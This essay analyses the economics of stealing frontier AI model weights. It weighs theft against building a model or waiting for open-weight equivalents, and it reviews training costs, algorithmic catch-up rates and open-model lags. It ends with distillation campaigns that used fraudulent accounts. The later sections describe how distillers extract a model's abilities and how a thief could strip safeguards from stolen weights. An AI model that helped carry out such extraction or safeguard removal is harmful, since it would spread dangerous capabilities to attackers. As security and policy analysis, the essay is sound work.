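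If a free equivalent takes 24 months to arrive, the thief's best alternative to stealing is to build a model, and the gain from theft is $1.45 billion. If a chip shortage halves the model's monthly value, but also doubles the cost of building to $2 billion and delays the thief's own model from month 5 to month 9, the gain rises to $1.65 billion. Export controls on chips could therefore make theft more or less tempting, though they seem more likely to make it less tempting as long as free equivalents arrive quickly.

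Export controls barely limit thieves who want to run only a few copies of a model. Eight chips can run a model like K3 but are far too few to train one, so a chip shortage can prevent a group from training its own model while barely limiting its use of a stolen one for small-scale hacking or weapons advice. A shortage limits mass surveillance, public sales and large-scale research much more.

### Speeding up the thief's own research

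Banerjee considers an unreleased model a good target mainly if it speeds up AI research. Outsiders cannot subscribe to an unreleased model or train on its answers, and a free equivalent will take longer to appear than one for a model already on sale. Even after a free equivalent appears, the thief can still benefit from discoveries it made using the stolen model.

The weights may also contain some know-how. Banerjee points out that if a developer trained the model on its internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on the post doubted that developers train models on such documents.

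One way to value a research speed-up is by the extra spending that would achieve the same thing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If half of that goes on research, a model that makes research 20% more productive is worth an extra $4 billion of research spending a year, and one that makes it five times as productive is worth an extra $80 billion. Anthropic's total sales were reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May, so the larger speed-up could be worth more than everything the company sells, while the smaller one would be worth less than a tenth as much as those sales.

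A thief can sell so little that the best use of the model may be to speed up the thief's own research, even modestly. By the same calculation, a 20% speed-up is worth $33 million a month to a rival that spends $2 billion a year on research, and a fivefold speed-up is worth about $670 million a month.

Banerjee's claim that a lagging country could use a stolen model to leap ahead seems too strong, because the developer still has the model and usually has more chips for running it and testing its ideas. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of researchers' output times computing power. A rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the chips then moves at about a third of the leader's pace. If the leader gets a model that multiplies its researchers' output by five, its pace rises 2.2-fold, and the rival now moves at only about a seventh of the leader's pace.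 Stealing the model brings the rival back to a third. The theft is worth a great deal, since it also gives the rival the leader's best current model, but the rival will start to fall behind again unless it finds more chips or steals the next model too.

Banerjee's fivefold speed-up is hypothetical, and the evidence so far points to a much smaller one. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, and a model that can't replace an employee may still save them a lot of time. Developers may also have better models that they haven't released.

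The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is indirect evidence of whether closed developers have a private speed advantage. If closed developers worked five times as fast as the others, the others would need five months to cover what the leaders had done in one, and the lag would grow by four months in every five. Epoch AI found that it had widened only slightly between October 2025 and mid-2026, so the leading companies probably had no private advantage of that size by early 2026. This test can't detect a more recent speed-up, because open-weight developers first have to catch up with models made before it began. It also can't detect a speed-up that open-weight developers share because they too use AI in their research.

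In the six-month example, the thief gets four months of use from the stolen copy, has a 30% chance of success and faces expected costs of $90 million. For the rival with the $2 billion research budget, a 20% speed-up would yield an expected gain of only $40 million, so theft for research alone would not pay. The theft would break even at a speed-up of about 45%, or somewhat less if the discoveries keep their value after a free equivalent arrives. A fivefold speed-up would raise the expected gain to about $800 million.

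## What it costs to build the same capability

A thief could build an equivalent model instead of stealing one, so the gain from theft is at most the money and time that would take. Published training costs differ widely, even for the same model. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put it at $40 million in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, but estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. None of these figures is the replication cost *R*, because they all leave out the work before the final training run.

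### What one training run costs

Cottier and colleagues, who work mostly at Epoch AI, reasoned that a developer still has its chips when a run ends. They therefore counted only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. Their formula for the hardware is roughly

cost = *V* × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where *V* is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as newer ones offer more computing power for the same money. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each for 100 days. The hardware is worth $300 million, and the run uses up about $26 million of that. Electricity averaged 9% of the combined cost in the runs they studied.

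Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, which probably explains RAND's figure for GPT-4. A newcomer without chips would have to rent or buy them, so $40 million is the cost to an established company that already has them.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a simpler rental calculation that also works for newer models. It divides the number of operations in a run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rent. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ a second. Denain and Wu assume that training usually achieves 15% to 35% of that maximum and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, repeating Grok 4's run would cost about $1.3 billion, within a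 range of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. The true figure may be towards the top of that range, because Grok 4's training included a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which uses chips less efficiently.

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and predicted a billion-dollar run by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts more recent growth at about 3.5-fold a year for cost and fivefold for computing power. Cost has grown more slowly than computing power because a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year (5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4). Individual models can depart from the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5.

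### Experiments, staff and data

Before the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed runs, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. At those ratios, a developer whose final run costs $1 billion spends between $4.4 billion and $10 billion on research compute in total.

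Someone copying an existing model shouldn't need all of that. Part of the money goes on research for later models, and a follower can learn which ideas are worth trying from publications, rumours and the leading model's behaviour. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit this prediction. MiniMax does, though its share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

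Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues examined four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, counting company shares as pay. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284. The study's totals omit data centre buildings and the cost of acquiring data. Omitting data costs matters more now than it did then because, according to Epoch AI's Anson Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

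AI companies' total budgets are far larger than the cost of any one model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's costs at almost $10 billion in one recent quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of this money pays for serving customers, which someone replicating a model would not have to do.

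For a model whose final run costs $1 billion, *R* is therefore probably a few billion dollars. In the earlier example with a 24-month open-weight lag, waiting became better than building once *R* passed $2.85 billion. A developer who judged the temptation to steal by the cost of the final run alone could easily get that comparison wrong.

### How catch-up progress is measured

A developer who starts a year later needs less compute to reach the same capability, because methods and data have improved. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach an existing capability. If it is tenfold, a developer can match today's model a year from now with a tenth of the compute.

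*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of matching it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks using nanochat, a recent program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. The cost fell from about $43,000 to $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The article roughly attributes sixfold of the drop to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better algorithms, 2.5-fold to more efficient use of the hardware and eightfold to better data.

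For larger models, researchers have to infer the rate from published test scores and estimates of training compute. In 2024 Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Their study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only the pre-training stage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 3.5-fold a year.

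Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability *C* and assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, whose members share a training method and therefore have the same *b*. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

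The result depends heavily on *k*. With Llama 2, *k* was 0.20 and the yearly fall was fourfold. With Llama 3.1, *k* was 0.12 and the yearly fall was 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range of estimates runs from no progress to 50-fold.

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was almost 60-fold. After considering other research, the author estimated a decline of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80%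 interval of 2 to 200.

As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with an eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same capability falls nearly 50-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the same tests. A follower who saves on training this way spends some of the savings on inference.

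### Reasons to doubt the higher figures

Developers may tune newer models to popular benchmarks, so a small model can match an older, larger one on tests without being as useful. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

The compute figures are a bigger problem. Few developers publish them, and MIRI's method always selects the model with the lowest figure, so a single underestimate can make progress look much faster. An early version of the analysis found about 200-fold progress because the estimates for a couple of models were wrong. Progress also looks faster if the first model to reach a capability used more compute than it needed. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, mostly because Grok 4 used compute inefficiently. Ho points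 out that treating this gap as a month of progress implies a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Some of the measured progress also comes from imitating stronger models. DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but it needed the original to learn from. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models. MIRI included them, reasoning that followers can use whatever models are available. That is reasonable for a model already on sale, but outsiders can't train on the answers of a model that its developer keeps private.

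Finally, many gains appear only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. The Transformer, the design most current language models use, needed about an eighth as much compute as an older design, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance, and 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Most of the later changes they tested saved less than half the compute, and the savings did not grow with scale.

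Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) with training compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but only about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.

Even the lower figure comes mostly from the one-off switch to the Transformer, a saving that a follower can't repeat when copying a model that is already a Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that other improvements to the core algorithms since 2018 add up to a less than tenfold gain, or about 30% a year, excluding gains from better data and distillation. However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million weights, and Ho notes that they extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute.

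Ho, who led the study that estimated a threefold rate, now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Tenfold seems a sensible central estimate, but the rate surely depends on who is catching up. A company with a large cluster and access to a stronger model's answers might manage 20-fold, while a group with neither could be closer to twofold or threefold.

### Old models get cheaper while new ones get dearer

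Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. The table shows what repeating it would cost later at two rates of catch-up progress, holding chip prices constant, and what a new frontier run would cost if the current trend continued.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating today's run, threefold progress | $1 billion | $333 million | $111 million |
| Repeating today's run, 20-fold progress | $1 billion | $50 million | $2.5 million |
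| New frontier run, 3.5-fold cost growth | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $12.3 billion |

After two years, the newest run costs about 110 times as much as repeating the old one if progress is threefold, and 4,900 times as much if it is 20-fold. Cheaper chips would widen the gap. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, repeating the old run after two years costs about $50 million in the threefold case and $1.1 million in the 20-fold case.

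The lowest figures are too low for *R* as a whole, because staff and data don't get cheaper as fast as the training run does. Cottier and colleagues put the median pay of a researcher or engineer at $330,000 a year, so a team of 50 costs $16.5 million a year, several times the cost of the run in the 20-fold case. When the run costs that little, the exact rate of catch-up progress has little effect on *R*.

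The training cost a thief avoids by stealing a particular model therefore shrinks every month. For the billion-dollar run, it falls to $577 million after six months if progress is threefold a year, and to $224 million if it is 20-fold. If developers can keep raising the money for more expensive runs, a thief who steals each new model as it appears avoids a larger cost every time, which makes lasting access more valuable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says the largest developers are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits.

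A follower that decides to build can also save money by starting later. The capability was valued earlier at $150 million a month, so waiting is worthwhile only while each additional month of delay cuts the cost of building by more than that. At threefold progress, the first month of delay saves about $88 million, so the follower should start at once. At 20-fold, the first month saves $221 million, the second $172 million and the third $134 million, so it should wait two months.

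### When money cannot buy the chips

These dollar figures assume that the follower can rent or buy as many chips as it wants. A criminal group may not find anyone willing to rent it a cluster, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. A government could build its own data centre, but Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. For an actor that can't readily get enough chips, *R* is mostly a question of how long training would take and whether it is possible at all.

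A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 560 million hours on an H100 running at 25% of its maximum speed. The largest known data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could finish it in 16 days. A site with 80,000 H100 equivalents, about the size of Huawei's at Horinger, would need nearly ten months, and an organisation with 20,000 would need more than three years.

That organisation would finish sooner by waiting for better methods. If training would take *T* years with today's methods and the compute requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, an organisation that starts after *s* years finishes after *s* + *T*/*g*ˢ years. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it finishes soonest by waiting about 14 months and then training for 11, or 25 months in total. If the requirement falls 20-fold each year, the best wait is 9 months, followed by 4 months of training,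 or 13 months in total.

Both totals are probably optimistic for someone with few chips, because some algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only to those with enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, someone with a small cluster would gain little by waiting for better algorithms.

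Theft can be very valuable when building the same capability would take much longer. If the capability is worth $150 million a month, stealing it in month 2 rather than finishing your own in month 25 is worth $3.45 billion, plus any savings on training. That figure applies only if no open-weight equivalent is released before month 25.

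## How quickly stolen weights lose their value

A thief who stole the weights of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its release day in June 2026 would have been ahead of the free alternatives for five months at most. Anthropic was selling a better model, Fable 5.1, twelve weeks after that release. Nine weeks later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download and which scored higher than Fable 5 on an index of benchmarks. These dates come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

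When the owner releases its next model, stolen weights lose value mainly for thieves who are competing with someone. A thief selling access loses customers, and a state trying to keep up with a rival falls behind again, but someone who stole the model for one particular job can carry on as before. The release of an equivalent open-weight model is worse for the thief, because everyone else can then get for free what the thief paid to steal. A stolen model can also lose value gradually, as the price of using an equivalent falls until owning one saves hardly any money.

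### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measured how many days each major open-weight model came out after the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

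Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. For the 2026 estimate, it used an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model available with the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time.

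The 5% rule favors open models. If they have to score strictly higher than the closed model, the lag rises to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open models trail the frontier in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result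 as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. In general ability, GLM-5.2 only matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

AISI warned that this result did not show whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains in April. Open models did not match them at first. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The best closed models got as far as running code of their choice in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

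By September the gap had narrowed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and say that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's findings are similar. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which points to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

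### Why the estimates differ

Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks, and some probably train their models to do well on them. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models when it came out in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using a set of tests that included two private ones. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's maths tests, which are public. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

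The same pattern appeared in spring 2026, when open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The lag here is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so, which is close to the definition of *L*. The private figure may be exaggerated because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work less well. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers that it set up itself, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months.

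Estimates of the lag also depend on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about 5 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and coding is one of Kimi K3's strengths.

Researchers also disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of agents. Cloutier and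 colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. However, open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, so the latest halving depends partly on which model the researchers chose.

The longer estimates are probably the better guide for anyone who wants a model for unfamiliar work. Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues picked, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

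### The lead of unreleased models

Almost all of these estimates count from the day a closed model was released or announced. A thief inside the developer's systems can take the weights earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that the version they used may not have been final. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Outsiders can't test the models that companies are holding back now, so nobody has measured the current lead.

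The time a model is kept secret adds to *L*, because the capability has existed for longer by the time a free equivalent arrives. Counting from 24 February, GLM-5.3 was about seven months behind Mythos Preview rather than five.

If a developer keeps a model private for as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release, *L* is about 11 months. In the running example, where the capability is worth $150 million a month, a thief who gets a copy working two months after training ends would gain almost $1.4 billion. If the developer had released the model as soon as it was trained, the thief would have gained $300 million.

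### When buying becomes cheaper than owning

Someone who can subscribe to a model would steal it mainly to save money, and that saving shrinks quickly as equally capable models get cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5-fold to 10-fold annual fall.

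Newer models can often do the same work with less computing, but a stolen model stays the same size. Its running cost therefore falls mainly as chips improve, by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

The company in the earlier example spends $750 million a year on tokens and could run a stolen copy for half as much. If prices fall 13-fold a year, subscribing to an equivalent model becomes cheaper than running the stolen one after just under four months. If they fall fivefold, this takes about seven months. If the company had its copy running by month 2, it would save roughly $10 million in total in the first case and $40 million in the second. Both amounts are well below the $90 million that the theft costs in the running example.

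For an intelligence agency that won't subscribe, an open-weight model may also be cheaper to run than the stolen one. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models at the developers' list prices, on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12. List prices include profit margins, so the gap in running costs may be narrower. Even so, a thief who is short of chips could get more work out of an open-weight model than out of a stolen one of equal ability.

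Eventually, running a model as capable as the stolen one takes very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

### Arriving too late

When a free equivalent is expected soon, *W* = *v*(*L* − *d*). In the running example, the thief breaks even only if the copy is working at least two months before the equivalent arrives. The table applies this formula to several of the measured lags.

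| Basis for the lag | *L* | *W* if the copy works from month 2 | Expected profit | Latest *d* that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months | $150 million | −$45 million | 1 month |
| Epoch AI, general ability, 2026 | 4 months | $300 million | $0 | 2 months |
| Barry, hacking skills | 6.5 months | $675 million | $113 million | 4.5 months |
| Private benchmarks, midpoint | 9 months | $1.05 billion | $225 million | 7 months |

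If a standard state operation (OC4) starts on the day a model appears and takes the full year, it misses every deadline in the table. By the time the thief has a copy, a free equivalent has been available for at least three months, and the developer has released newer models. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, or about seven a year.

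A criminal group that needs several months might narrowly succeed if the longer lag estimates are correct. Short lags do much more to deter thieves who start after a model is announced than intruders who already have access when training ends.

### Advantage fades, but ability does not

The commercial or military advantage a stolen model gives depends on how it compares with rival models. A model that writes better code than any competitor's is worth less once the competitors catch up, even though it writes the same code as before. But a model's ability to do a particular kind of harm doesn't depend on what other models can do. If it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can still do so after its developer has released three better ones.

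An interviewer asked Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, whether stolen weights lose their value as soon as a new generation of models arrives. Nevo accepted that newer models matter for competition between countries, though a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But Nevo was most worried about somebody using a model to do something terrible, and the developer having an even more capable model a few months later would not reduce that harm.

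This is a good answer to the argument that the owner's next release makes a theft harmless, but a weaker one where open-weight models are catching up. Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, the thief has nothing that other attackers lack, and the theft has brought the danger forward by *L* − *d* months. With lags of 4 to 10 months, a theft also seems unlikely to give the thief an advantage that lasts years, unless open releases stop or the thief uses the model to speed up its own research.

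An attacker who can wait may not need to steal the weights. Suppose a criminal wants to use a model for one large fraud, and values money a year from now at 10% less than money today. Waiting four months for a free model that is equally capable would cost that criminal only about 3% of the value of the proceeds.

Waiting for an open-weight model is riskier if the targets are improving their defences. AISI describes the time open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A thief with a copy during those months could have exploited flaws that defenders had not yet repaired, and some of those attacks would no longer have worked by the time GLM-5.3 came out. So even a model's absolute hacking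 ability can lose some of its value as software gets safer.

However, security fixes take time to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren applies the obsolescence argument to policy. Uren takes a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept out of the wrong hands. In July, the best closed models could still do things that Kimi K3 could not, so stealing one would have given an attacker a real advantage for a month or two, though keeping such abilities out of the wrong hands may be impossible in the long run.

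### What would lengthen the lag

The lag is short because a few companies give away some of their best models, and they could stop. On 3 December the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had kept their models private, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. In the running example, the longer lag raises *W* from $150 million to $600 million, which makes an otherwise loss-making theft profitable.

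Meta published its Llama models for years, but it sells access to Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published the same month, scored 152. The frontier usually advances that much in about three months. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but sells others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

The lag could also grow if a closed developer found a new way to make models. In Cloutier and colleagues' history, the gap opens at the start of each era, when one company makes an advance, and closes as others copy it. Copying may be slower if the company keeps its model private, because others then can't distill it. The Decoder links the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to allegations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models.

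Forecasts of the lag have a wide margin of error. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended past trends to forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general ability about 11 months after its announcement, or just under 9 months if the fastest companies kept up their pace. Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's after seven months. But Raschka's index also comes from Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3 did better on that company's main index than on Epoch AI's, so the forecast could still be right.

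Open developers may also hold back only their most dangerous models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Five weeks later, CAISI was already describing it as open-weight. If open developers held such models back for years, the lag would grow most for the abilities that worry Nevo, and a thief could keep a dangerous advantage for that long.

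## Distillation, stolen methods and other substitutes for the weights

Instead of stealing a model's weights, a would-be thief can wait for a free equivalent or build one. A third option is distillation, which Chinese AI companies appear to have used heavily. It costs far less than building a model from nothing and can be quicker than waiting, so it reduces the gain from theft. A rival can also steal a developer's methods, hire its engineers, or rent its model through a middleman.

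### How distillation transfers ability

Distillation works like ordinary training, except that a stronger model, the teacher, writes the examples. The distiller sends the teacher many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to predict them token by token. Whenever the student gives a low probability to the token the teacher chose, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

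An answer alone reveals little about how to reach it, so distillers prefer answers that include the reasoning. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning partly to make distillation harder. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning and write the tens of thousands of practice tasks that such training needs.

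At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens of a model's answers cost only $25,000. But the distiller also needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it, which rules out a criminal group with a single eight-chip server.

Distillation can't teach a student model what the teacher model refuses to output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Someone with Fable's weights could have tried to remove those safeguards. A student model also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, so any dangerous abilities it does learn come without them.

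It is less clear how much distillation improves a model on subjects outside the collected answers. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilled models could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either. If Moonshot did distil Claude to make Kimi K3, that model's poor hacking results suggest that the hardest skills don't transfer so easily.

### The accusations

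In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about distillation that accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. According to ASIS International, the White House planned to share information about such campaigns with American AI companies and was seeking ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

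The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

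The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely cited training cost misleading. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million, and many people took this as a sign that China had found a much cheaper way to make AI. According to the advisory, the figure omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation.

DeepSeek probably paid little for that data. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens cost $250,000, less than 5% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek saved more by not having to develop the teacher model, an expense that would never appear in its own accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to bigger omissions from the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

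The advisory's dates are also puzzling. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which came out months after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of R1 and V3, but it could not have used them to train the original versions that drew so much attention.

Anthropic has published more detailed figures. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. In a letter of 10 June, relayed by Euronext, the company attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Its September figures are higher still:

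| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

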